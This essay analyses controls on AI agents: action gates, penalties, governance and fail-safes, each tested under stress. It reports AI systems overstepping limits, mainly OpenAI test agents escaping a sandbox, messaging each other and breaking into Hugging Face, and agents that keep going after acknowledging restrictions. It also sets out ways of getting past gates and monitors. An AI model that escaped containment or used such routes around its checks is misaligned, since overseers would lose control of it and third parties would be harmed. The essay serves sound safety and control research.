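# Controls on AI systems: hard limits, incentives, governance and fail-safes, and how far each holds under stress

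## What are the four kinds of control, and what is meant by relying on one?

An AI control is any arrangement by which people limit, steer, inspect, stop or reverse what an AI system does, and a control surface is any point in the system where they can do so. In STAMP, an accident model from safety engineering, a system is safe while it operates within stated bounds, called safety constraints, and a controller acts to keep it there. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) extends this model to systems that contain AI. Controls matter more now that companies run AI agents, which work through a task in many steps by running commands, editing files and calling online services. An agent's mistake can therefore empty a database, which is worse than the bad paragraph that usually results from a chatbot's mistake.

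### The model, the surrounding program and the system

People use "the AI" to mean three different things. The model is the trained network, which only produces outputs from inputs. The surrounding program is ordinary software that runs the model, holds its credentials (the passwords and keys that give access to other systems) and turns its outputs into actions. The AI system is the model, the surrounding program and the tools they can reach.

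When an agent deletes a file, the model outputs text in an agreed format that names a delete command. A program recognizes the format, runs any checks its developers wrote, executes the command and adds the result to the model's next input. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on this division in its coding agent, Claude Code, where the program enforces the permission rules and instructions to the model change only what the model attempts.

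Suppose a company lets an agent manage its cloud account (the rented servers and storage behind its website). The agent has a budget of $10,000 a month, and it can create servers and delete data. It could overspend, or it could delete something the company needs and may not be able to recover.

### The four kinds

The four kinds of control differ in what has to go right for them to work. Hard limits depend on a mechanism outside the model, incentives on the model's own dispositions, governance on people doing their jobs, and fail-safes on a mechanism that acts after something has failed.

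A hard constraint is a limit that something outside the model enforces. It holds whatever the model outputs, as long as the enforcing mechanism works. It is usually an action gate, a check in the surrounding program that allows or blocks each action before the program carries it out. For the cloud account, the gate could add up the month's spending so far, the cost of keeping the current servers running until the month ends, and the cost of the server the agent requests, then block the request if the total exceeds $10,000. With $8,200 spent, $1,300 committed to current servers and $700 requested for a new one, the total is $10,200, so the gate blocks the request. The model can't argue its way past the gate, because the gate takes only numbers as input. Engineers can sometimes prove that the limit holds for gates this simple.

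A soft constraint is a penalty, trained preference or instruction that makes an action less likely without making it impossible. The agent's developer might have trained it with a reward that falls with every dollar it spends, or the company might instruct it to ask before deleting anything. Both controls work only if the model is disposed to act accordingly. Soft constraints cover cases that gates can't. Nobody can write an exact rule against wasteful spending, but a trained model may recognize much of it.

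A governance control is a rule or practice that people follow to grant access, approve actions, or keep and audit records. In the cloud account, a named engineer approves every deletion of customer data, and a colleague reviews the log each month. These controls fail when the engineer approves deletions without reading the requests. A budget alert that emails the finance department is also a governance control, because it stops nothing unless somebody acts on the email.

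A fail-safe halts a system, or returns it to an earlier or simpler state, after other controls have failed. Cloud providers sell one that fits the example, a spending cap. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, the provider automatically pauses a service once its estimated cost passes 100% of the budget, and the pause lasts until the next budget period unless the customer lifts it by hand. Unlike the action gate, which acts before money is committed, the cap acts afterwards. Google Cloud warns that enforcement is not instantaneous, because cost reports arrive late, and that the customer pays any overage. If the reports lagged by six hours and the agent had started servers costing $500 an hour, the company could owe $3,000 beyond its cap. The trade outlet IT Brief UK adds that during the public preview a cap covers one service in one project, so it would not catch an agent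 that overspends elsewhere in the account.

### Three borderline cases

The instruction "never delete production data", placed in the system prompt (the text a developer puts ahead of everything the user types), is a soft constraint despite its absolute wording, because it works only if the model follows it. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) calls an instruction "the wrong tool" for something that absolutely must not happen. The model follows it most of the time, but can fail to do so under pressure, in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or after a prompt injection (text planted in a file or web page to hijack the agent). Claude Code also compresses the conversation when a session grows long, and instructions that belong to one subfolder then disappear until the agent opens a file there again. For real prohibitions, Anthropic recommends permissions and hooks. A hook is a handler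 that the surrounding program triggers at fixed moments, such as before each tool call, and it can block the call.

Some hooks run a fixed script, and others use a model to make the check. With the second kind, the program always triggers the check, but the result depends on a trained network's judgment.

Learned filters have the same structure. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen conversations for dangerous content to block universal jailbreaks, attack strategies that work across many different questions. Anthropic reports that participants in a public contest found one such jailbreak against an early version. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) put a later version through more than 1,700 hours of attacks, and no attack produced answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is good evidence about the attacks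 people tried, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifiers would block others.

The numbers for filters on actions are more informative. Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces the human approver with a classifier, itself a language model, that judges each risky action before the program runs it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The filter missed 17% of them, while blocking only 0.4% of harmless actions. With so few cases, the 95% interval on that 17% runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of these misses, the filter detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to.

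A learned filter is better counted as a soft constraint, even though it is installed in the surrounding program like a hard one. A hard constraint holds whatever the model outputs, but some outputs get past a learned filter. The filter depends on a trained disposition, as other soft constraints do, but in a second network. It is still useful. Anthropic's engineers remove the agent's own messages from the filter's input, so the agent can't use them to win approval.

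A permission combines a governance control with a hard constraint, because people grant it and code enforces it. Course slides from UT Austin separate two questions, what an agent can touch and when it must ask. Someone has to answer both in advance, and many people do so carelessly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing shell commands without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. In another case from the article, an engineer asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the whole account. Auto mode caught the mistake. Had someone approved that role, the cloud provider's code would have enforced it without protecting the account. Relying on a permission therefore requires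 evidence that it was granted appropriately, as well as evidence that the code enforces it.

### Other ways of dividing the ground

The University of York's white paper *AI Guardrails* (2024) examines whether the common talk of "guardrails" is too simple, and draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control the risks of AI. Workplace safety has a well-known ranking of controls, in this order: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and protective equipment. The first option, removing the hazard, is easy to forget once an agent is running. If the cloud agent doesn't need to delete data, the company can withhold the power to delete, and then it needs no rule about when the agent may use that power.

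Other schemes classify controls by location. The AI safety organization Apollo Research separates what is intrinsic to an AI system, its capabilities and propensities, from what is extrinsic to it. Apollo considers an approach that starts from capabilities too immature to support systematic governance, so it looks for controls outside the system. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) describes layers of control, from the physical to the socio-technical, and asks how controls at different layers can work together. Classifying by location puts the budget gate and the learned filter in the same group, since both sit outside the model, even though they fail in quite different ways.

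*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight by timing and role. Control is operational, takes place before or during the system's operation, and prevents failures. Oversight takes place afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs them or creates incentives to avoid further ones. Oversight that is meant to prevent harm must act through a control. An auditor who spots a runaway agent, for example, needs a way to stop it.

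Manheim and Homewood also show that the answer depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A factory line with a quality inspector can be an automated process plus an overseer, or a single system with a human in its loop. The spend cap can likewise be a remedy applied to the agent from outside, or a feedback mechanism inside the agent-plus-billing system. The drawback of their scheme here is that system prompts, safety training and sandboxes all count as control exercised in advance. They treat a user who trains the safety behavior out of a model as circumventing a control, which is fair, but a company choosing between an instruction and a gate needs to know which of the two the model can override.

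In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's account, an AI goes rogue when it judges its best rogue option better than its best cooperative one. Developers can shape its motivations, which determine how it ranks its options, or change the options themselves by closing off rogue ones or making cooperation more attractive. The options also depend on the AI's capabilities and its environment, which contains both guards, who notice and respond, and passive barriers, like prison bars. The account makes explicit, as the four kinds of control do not, that a barrier a capable system could sometimes get past may still deter it by lowering its odds of success. It doesn't cover the many harms that involve no rogue choice. Anthropic's engineers list overeagerness, honest mistakes and prompt injection alongside misaligned goals as reasons for dangerous actions. They had specific examples of the first two from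 internal testing, and reported that they did not currently see misaligned goals in practice.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, define controllability as a property of the whole system. A system is controllable if explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain it while it runs, and if it stays useful when no such signal is present. The second condition rules out a system that never does anything. They ask for five things: authority (higher-priority signals take precedence), interruptibility, enforcement at runtime, persistence over long tasks, and records that people can audit. They mainly contrast a system that is safer in expectation with one that somebody can stop. In their tests, agents often acknowledged a restriction and carried on anyway. Training can make the cloud agent delete the wrong thing half as often,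 but that doesn't give the engineer on duty a way to halt it when it does.

### Stress

A control that works under normal conditions may fail under stress, which here means conditions that strain the control. Stress takes four forms.

Stronger incentives increase the reward for getting around a control. If the agent's training rewarded it for keeping the website up, a surge in traffic makes exceeding the budget more rewarding than it was in testing. Incentives also put pressure on people, such as the manager who could raise the limit and wants the site back up.

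An adversary deliberately looks for the weakest point. The adversary may be the AI system itself or an outsider who plants instructions in a support ticket. Average failure rates are misleading in this case because an attacker who finds one input that works can use it again.

Unfamiliar inputs are those that the designers or the training did not cover, and hard constraints can fail on them too. For example, if the provider introduces a new type of server that is missing from the gate's price list, and the gate treats a missing price as zero, the agent can order a thousand of those servers.

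Too little time or staff mostly affects controls that need people. Manheim and Homewood describe the basic problem, which is that harm arrives faster than a person can understand and react. Carlsmith separates scarcity (too few reviewers for the number of actions) from latency (reviewers who respond too late). As an example of scarcity, if reviewers check a random 10% of actions and the damage takes three actions, the chance that all three escape review is 0.9³, or about 73%. Reviewers' attention can also run short. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session's approval prompts. Testers blocked about 17% of these early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

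### Reliance

Relying on a control means accepting the claim that, with control C in place and under conditions K, hazard H occurs with probability no greater than ε. This is narrower than the claim that "the agent is under control", which nobody can check. For a hard constraint, ε is the chance that the enforcing mechanism fails or has a gap. For a soft constraint, it is a rate that somebody has to measure. Safety engineers at the University of York call justified confidence of this kind "assurance", and want it for the human controls as well as for the machine.

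For the budget gate, the claim might be that the gate keeps the agent from committing more than $10,000 in a calendar month, provided that every server request passes through it, the price list is complete, and the agent can't obtain other credentials. This claim covers only overspending. The gate would let the agent delete the customer database, because that lowers the bill. Manheim and Homewood propose a documentation form with much the same content, listing the risks a method addresses, the conditions that make it feasible, the ways it can fail, and when someone will review it.

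Such a claim depends heavily on its conditions, as the figures for auto mode show. The version that missed 17% of real overeager actions missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to smuggle data out. A later version missed 11% of the dangerous commands from the study of human testers and 7% of a set of attacks built with Apollo Research. Changes to the filter explain part of that spread, but the first two figures are for the same version, so no single number describes the filter's reliability. Anthropic's engineers themselves wrote that auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, which would include the company's cloud account.

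Conditions also change after people start to depend on a control. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that a passenger can take the wheel in heavy rain. The plan may be sound until a family uses the car to send the children to school alone, which makes the assumption false even though the car hasn't changed.

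## When does a hard limit on an AI system hold?

A hard limit holds only if its mechanism works and its rule covers the harm people want to prevent. On an agent, the limit is usually an action gate. One request to the cloud account's gate shows where either part can fail.

The surrounding program turns the model's text into a structured request with a server type, a quantity and a duration, and rejects any text it can't parse. The gate looks up the state it needs and checks the request against its rule. If the request passes, the program sends it to the cloud provider. If it fails, the program discards it and puts a refusal in the model's next input, so the model can propose something else.

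The gate allows action a in state s only if the rule φ(s, a) is true. For the budget, φ is the inequality S + C + p(a) ≤ 10,000, where S is the money spent, C is the money committed to current servers and p(a) is the cost of the new server.

The gate has to check each request against the current state. Suppose S + C is $9,500 and two requests for $400 servers arrive together. If the gate checks both before it records either, each check gives $9,900 and passes, and the company ends up committed to $10,300. To prevent this, the gate has to reserve the money in the same step as the check.

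### Where a check can sit

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, sets out a design for governing agents that use tools. The name stands for state, action space, reward and constraints. The design has four places for a check:

- A pre-action gate evaluates a request before the program sends it. The budget rule belongs here.
- An action-time monitor checks an action while it runs. It could cut off a bulk copy of data once the copy passes a size limit.
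- A post-action auditor checks what has already happened, such as whether last week's servers sat idle.
- An escalation router passes a request to a person, who has to answer while the action is still reversible.

Besanson places hard constraints before or during dispatch, the moment when the program sends the action. A later check can detect a violation but can't prevent it. A check during the action is weaker than one before it, because part of the action has already happened. That may be tolerable for a bulk copy, but a check at that stage doesn't help with an email.

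A hard rule should be one that a procedure can check before an action is carried out. The procedure has to return yes or no every time, using information available at that moment, and quickly enough that the agent can still do its job. It can check whether a purchase keeps the total under $10,000, but not whether a server will turn out to be worth its cost, because that depends on next week's traffic. When a rule can't be checked this way, designers often substitute a cruder one that can. Instead of "never lose data the company needs", they might enforce "never delete a table without a backup less than a day old". This blocks some harmless deletions, and it allows a disastrous one if the backup is corrupt.

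Besanson tested the design on a simulated purchasing task with 50 random seeds. When the rules were exact, the agents committed no hard violations. When Besanson added errors to the rules and their enforcement, the remaining violations grew with those errors, not with the number of opportunities to break a rule. This is roughly what the design implies. Besanson presents the simulation as a test of the mechanism, not an estimate of how it would perform in a real company.

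Real agents can also retry. If a gate allows one forbidden request in 1,000, independently each time, an agent that makes 2,000 attempts has about an 86% chance of getting at least one through. An agent that learns from each refusal could have a higher chance.

Delegation creates another gap, because if the cloud agent hands work to a second agent with its own $10,000 gate, the two can spend $20,000 between them. In Besanson's design, the second agent inherits the first one's constraints, and delegation can't give it more authority.

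### Looking further ahead with a shield

An action that breaks no rule can still lead to a situation where no safe action is left. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues addressed this problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards by trial and error, so it will try dangerous actions unless something blocks them.

Engineers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and add a model of how the environment can respond to each action. An algorithm then computes the states from which the controller can follow the rule forever, even if the environment always responds in the worst way the model allows. The shield permits an action only if every result possible under the model is one of those states. It can either give the learner a list of safe actions or replace the learner's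 choice when it is unsafe.

One of their examples is a water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Suppose the tank holds 100 liters, an open valve adds up to 2 liters a second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. At 95 liters the tank is still within its limit, but opening the valve could bring it to 101, so the shield keeps the valve shut. The budget gate also looks ahead, to a lesser extent, when it counts the cost of running current servers until the end of the month.

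The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the environment. If the valve can add 3 liters a second but the model assumes less, the shield may let the tank overflow. An engineer can measure a valve, but nobody can list everything that might happen when an agent sends a message to a customer or runs code from the internet. Shields of this kind therefore suit small, well-described systems much better than general-purpose agents.

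### Withheld credentials and network isolation

It is often simpler not to give the agent the means to act. If the cloud agent's key can create servers but can't delete databases, the provider rejects every deletion request made with that key, whatever the surrounding program does. The limit fails if the agent finds another key, such as one an engineer left in a configuration file.

Network isolation applies the same idea to communication. The strictest version allows no outside connections. A more common version blocks everything except a short list of approved destinations. Each approved destination becomes part of the boundary, because an agent that can reach a service may be able to reach something else through it.

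Isolation also depends on someone setting it up correctly. Meta disclosed in August 2026 that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system over the internet. The cause was a misconfiguration by an outside testing company, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

### The three conditions for a reference monitor

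Security engineers have had a standard for such mechanisms since 1972, when James Anderson described the reference monitor in his *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is a component that checks programs' attempts to use protected resources. It must check every attempt, the programs it checks must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Besanson treats SARC's checkpoints as reference monitors for agents.

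The budget gate loses its guarantee if any of these conditions fails.

Suppose the agent is allowed to write autoscaling rules, which tell the provider to add servers when traffic rises. The gate approves a new rule because creating one costs nothing. At the next surge, the provider starts forty servers without any request passing through the gate.

Or suppose the gate reads its prices from a file in a code repository that the agent maintains. While tidying the file, the agent changes a price from $700 to $7.00, possibly without meaning to. The gate still does its arithmetic correctly, but it uses the wrong price.

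Size also matters, because nobody can show that a large gate is free of bugs that would let requests past the limit. Suppose the finance team keeps adding discounts, currencies and exceptions until the gate runs to 30,000 lines, including a refund routine that accepts negative quantities. A request for minus five servers then lowers the committed total and makes room for real ones. Even if a gate that large has no such bug and the limit holds, the company no longer has grounds for relying on it.

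It is hard to make a control small enough to analyze completely. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. It had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took around 20 person-years. The Linux kernel, which most cloud sandboxes rely on, has tens of millions of lines. A learned filter does not meet this condition, because nobody can analyze a large neural network completely.

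### When the limit holds and harm comes anyway

A gate that meets all three conditions still enforces only its own rule. It can stop a breach, in which the agent does something the rule forbids, but not a permitted route, in which the agent causes harm while obeying the rule.

Suppose the cloud agent has no permission to delete customer data, but it may edit the settings of a nightly cleanup job that can. It shortens the retention period from ten years to ten days, and the job deletes the data that night, even though the agent stayed within its limit. Similarly, an agent may have good reasons to read customer records and to send email, but shouldn't send the records by email. A gate that checks each action separately would allow both steps.

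Besanson discusses a proposal by Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy for cases like this one. Each policy considers the path so far and the next action, and returns a probability that the action violates it. This catches more than a gate without memory, but somebody has to choose the probability at which the program blocks the action.

Engineers respond to a breach by fixing the mechanism, but when harm comes by a route the rules permit, they have to change the rule, which usually means giving up something useful. Such harm is also harder to notice, because the gate's log shows only approved actions. Besanson warns that if the rules miss a class of harmful actions, people can audit the system well but against the wrong specification.

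### Is containment undecidable?

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) that no algorithm can reliably contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. In their view, fixing bugs and choosing better rules would not solve this problem.

No procedure can take any program and input and always determine correctly whether running them would harm people. If one existed, we could use it to determine whether an arbitrary program T ever finishes. We would build a new program that first runs T, in a way that can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm exactly when T finishes, so checking it for harm would settle whether T finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure solves it for every program.

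The argument depends on the AI being able to run any program, which Alfonseca and colleagues take to follow from its generality. It also depends on requiring the checker to always answer, be right about every program, and judge the whole run in advance. Real computers have finite memory, which technically makes the question decidable, but they have too many possible states for this to help in practice.

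A gate doesn't need to classify every program correctly. It can allow an action only if it can establish within, say, one second that the action meets the rule, and block everything else. Such a gate never allows a forbidden action. It blocks some harmless ones, and the theorem implies that it always will for a broad enough class of programs. The Linux kernel uses this approach for eBPF programs, which are small pieces of code that users load into it. A verifier checks each program before it runs and rejects any it can't show to be safe, including some harmless ones.

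The gate can also check one action at a time. It can easily determine whether $9,500 plus $400 exceeds $10,000, however strange the computation that produced the model's request.

A gate can stay safe by refusing whatever it can't verify, but this can make the agent less useful. With the budget limit, the agent loses almost nothing, because nearly every request comes with a price. But suppose the agent wants to run a 200-line repair script, which must not delete customer data. No general method can decide whether every possible script meets that rule. The company could ban scripts and offer a dozen fixed commands, but then the agent couldn't fix an unusual fault overnight, which may be the reason the company wanted an agent. If the company makes an exception for scripts, the agent can again run programs that can compute anything inside the boundary.

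The theorem shows that a gate can't be both perfectly safe and perfectly permissive for arbitrary programs, but it doesn't show that hard limits are impossible. A limit on "harm" in general faces a more basic problem than computability, because nobody has written down a rule φ that means "harmless".

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the classifiers its products use to block dangerous cyber activity, so isolation was the main safeguard.

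In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated". It was supposed to allow network access only for installing software packages, through a third-party service that OpenAI hosted itself. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that some research tasks needed packages or web access, and that the controls balanced security against utility based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time. In most tests, OpenAI also intended each agent to work separately from the others.

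Both assumptions failed. Agents reached the internet through previously unknown vulnerabilities in the package service, and they also used the service to exchange messages. In the terms above, the loss of network isolation was a breach, but the messaging began through a permitted route. The agents first posted messages using credentials OpenAI had given them for installing packages, without exploiting any vulnerability.

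The workloads had no direct internet access, but OpenAI concluded that this restriction was not enough when the workloads could reach shared services that were connected to the internet. The package service had become part of the boundary, and it was a large commercial product, very unlike Anderson's small, fully analyzed monitor. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

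The agents also put unusual pressure on the limit. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. OpenAI had reported in July that earlier models stopped when they hit a sandbox restriction, whereas a newer one often kept trying. A sandbox's good record with the earlier models was therefore partly due to those models stopping when they were blocked.

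*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) summarizes an investigation by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's dataset service and obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also used credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and OpenAI had no control over those credentials.

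| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team observes an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to the evaluation; on-call staff advise that stopping it is not required |
| July 4–5 | The package service fails under agent activity; OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume after repairs |
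| July 8 | Agents regain internet access |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | An alert about activity inside OpenAI's own network starts an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems. It could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible but didn't know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later the companies found that credentials OpenAI had recovered from its agents' files matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

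Attribution took four days from Hugging Face's disclosure, nine from the first compromise of its production systems, and about eight weeks from the late-May observations. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or grasp the significance of the agents' communication. Responders inside the company had already identified the board on June 27, but nobody had stopped the tests as a result.

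OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, were not running on these evaluations. The company says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI also says it used what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behavior. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the missed warnings, and of how OpenAI traced the intrusion to itself, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

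### How OpenAI changed its containment

OpenAI first removed the package service from the affected research environment and blocked all outbound traffic from workloads there. The plan in its technical report assumes that any single workload, service or machine may be compromised. It moves risky code into virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the wider computing cluster. Other controls are meant to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries, as Anderson's condition against tampering requires.

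Another model escaped while this work was under way. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20 an internal research model found a gap in the network filtering of a restricted training environment. Monitoring caught it within 15 minutes, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers. The two escapes differ in many ways, but comparing them suggests that detection had improved faster than prevention.

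OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company went further on October 23 and ended internet access for frontier models during training. Training offline removes a route that OpenAI had previously tried to guard, much as elimination removes a hazard in the workplace-safety ranking of controls.

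OpenAI also set its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks among their findings. It's better for OpenAI to find such gaps than for a model in training to find them, but finding so many kinds is also a reason to expect more. A search that found no gaps would show only that these models had found none with the computing power they were given.

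By November, OpenAI's research workloads had three nested barriers: a sandbox that restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine around it, and a network and cloud boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also monitors all frontier model output and has a central system for halting research jobs. OpenAI says it puts isolation first because it can't yet rely on alignment alone (the model's trained disposition to act as its developers intend) to prevent harm during research.

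That order changes once OpenAI's employees start using a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* limits sandbox containment to the research stage and switches to alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, when the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. A coding assistant needs access to the code to be useful, so OpenAI relies much more on how the model is disposed to behave.

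## What happens to penalties and trained preferences under pressure?

Once an agent has access to source code or the internet, much depends on what it is inclined to do with that access. Developers shape this with rewards, penalties and instructions, all of which are soft constraints. Under pressure, the benefit of a breach can outweigh the penalty. The agent can also persuade itself that it isn't committing a breach, in which case a larger penalty won't deter it.

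### A limit on the average

The mathematics of penalties starts from a constrained decision problem. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Over a whole run it produces a total reward R and a total cost C, both partly random. The designer wants the policy that solves

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where E is the average over all possible runs and d is the budget. When rewards and costs build up over a sequence of actions, this is called a constrained Markov decision process, and Besanson shows how to translate a SARC specification into one.

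The penalty form drops the constraint and charges the agent for cost instead:

maximize E[R − λC].

Here λ is the penalty for each unit of cost. A higher λ makes the agent incur less cost, so the designer adjusts it until the average cost is near d.

In both forms, the budget applies to an average. Suppose the cloud agent can run the website each month on a lean plan, which costs $6,000 and earns 10 points of reward, or on a generous plan, which costs $14,000 and earns 14. With an average budget of $10,000, the best policy is to choose the plan each month by flipping a fair coin. Average spending is then $10,000, but the agent overspends by $4,000 in half the months.

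Even this policy is hard to find with the penalty form, because no value of λ makes the agent prefer the mixture. The generous plan earns 4 more points than the lean one and costs $8,000 more, so the agent always chooses the generous plan when λ is below half a point per $1,000 and the lean plan when λ is above that.

A limit on the average does mean "never" in one case, when C counts forbidden events and d is zero. A count is never negative, so the average can be zero only if the events don't happen. But this only specifies which policies are acceptable, and something still has to make the agent follow one of them.

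### When a breach pays

Like a fine, a penalty F deters a breach worth G, detected with probability p, only if F > G/p. Suppose an agent can gain 50 points by breaking a rule, a monitor detects 90% of breaches, and the penalty is 100. The expected penalty is 90, so the breach leaves the agent 40 points worse off. If the gain rises to 200, the agent comes out 110 ahead. If the gain stays at 50 but detection falls to 20%, the expected penalty is only 20 and the agent comes out 30 ahead.

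This assumes that the agent keeps its gain when the monitor catches it. If it loses the gain too, the 200-point breach is no longer worthwhile at 90% detection, because the agent keeps the 200 points only one time in ten, so the expected result is 20 − 90 = −70. The 50-point breach is still worthwhile at 20% detection, with an expected result of 40 − 20 = 20. Taking back the gain therefore helps a lot when the temptation is large, but much less when monitoring is poor.

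Each kind of stress changes one of these numbers. A surge in traffic raises G for an agent whose reward depends on keeping the website up. A shortage of reviewers lowers p, and an agent that can choose how to commit a breach may lower p further by picking a method the monitor is bad at detecting. The agent acts on its own estimate of p, which may be too high or too low.

### A penalty tuned to a budget

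Besanson's *Green SARC* (2026) applies the SARC design to what agents cost to run and includes a simulation that compares a penalty with a gate. The simulated agent has a fixed budget B and receives a stream of possible actions with uncertain costs. Under the penalty, it takes an action if the action's value exceeds λ times its cost. Under the gate, it takes an action only if the forecast cost fits within the remaining budget.

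With a low penalty weight λ, the agent spent 1.7 times the budget, and with a high λ it left money unused. When Besanson tuned λ so that average spending matched the budget, the agent went over on 91.5% of random seeds. If spending were spread symmetrically around the budget, it would go over about half the time, and Besanson doesn't explain why the rate is so much higher. With the gate, the agent never went over budget and used 99.9% of it.

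The simulation used synthetic costs and no language model. The penalty was also particularly simple, because the agent applied the same λ whether its budget was full or empty. An agent that could see its balance and raised λ as the money ran out would probably do much better, so some of the gate's advantage comes from using the balance, which the penalty didn't take into account. The simulation is good evidence that a fixed penalty can't replace a cap, but it doesn't indicate how often a trained model would overspend.

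The gate has a weakness, because nobody knows exactly what a call to a model will cost until the model has finished writing. On real conversations, a forecast margin meant to cover 95% of costs covered about 92%, because the errors didn't follow the bell curve that the method assumed. Setting the margin from past errors brought coverage back to about 95%. In another test, an attacker wrote prompts that made the model produce long outputs, and the gate admitted all of them even though they cost 3.8 times what it had allowed for. A gate on servers with a listed price doesn't have this problem.

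### Can a finite penalty mean "never"?

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that a finite penalty isn't enough for a rule that should always take priority. They consider an AI that must obey shutdown commands and otherwise do its job well. Its utility is the value of its work plus a bonus γ for obeying, and losing the bonus has the same effect as a penalty.

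A finite bonus γ works for a single task. If disobeying could improve the result by at most 30 points, any γ above 30 is enough. But if one act of disobedience lets the agent carry on with several such tasks, a γ of 100 outweighs the possible gain from three of them (90 points) but not from four (120 points). The bonus therefore has to grow with the number of tasks, which nobody knows in advance.

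Making γ infinite causes a different problem. Infinity plus 5 is no smaller than infinity plus 20, so the agent's utility no longer ranks good work above bad when both are obedient. Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic utility instead, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. The agent compares its options on obedience first and uses the value of the work only to break ties, so no amount of good work can make up for disobedience. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because they lack the Archimedean property of ordinary numbers, that enough small amounts always add up to more than any large one.

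Besanson reaches a similar conclusion with a smaller example. A risky action earns G with probability 1 − ε and causes a violation with probability ε, which carries a penalty M. A safe action earns nothing. The agent prefers the risky action whenever (1 − ε)G − εM > 0, which means ε < G/(G + M). For any finite M, the agent still prefers the risky action if ε is small enough.

One reply is that the designer may know limits on G and ε before choosing M. By the same inequality, the penalty deters the agent whenever M > G(1 − ε)/ε. If G is never above 200 and ε is never below 1%, any penalty above 19,800 is enough. Likewise, in the earlier example, where gains are at most 200 and detection is at least 20%, a penalty above 1,000 deters every breach. The argument against finite penalties depends on G rising or ε falling after the designer has set the penalty, so this reply holds only if the designer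 knows the worst case in advance.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives each value a finite weight and leaves gaps between the weights, so that a higher value outweighs everything below it. When the agent learns these values imperfectly, violations grow in proportion to the errors and shrink as the designer widens the gaps.

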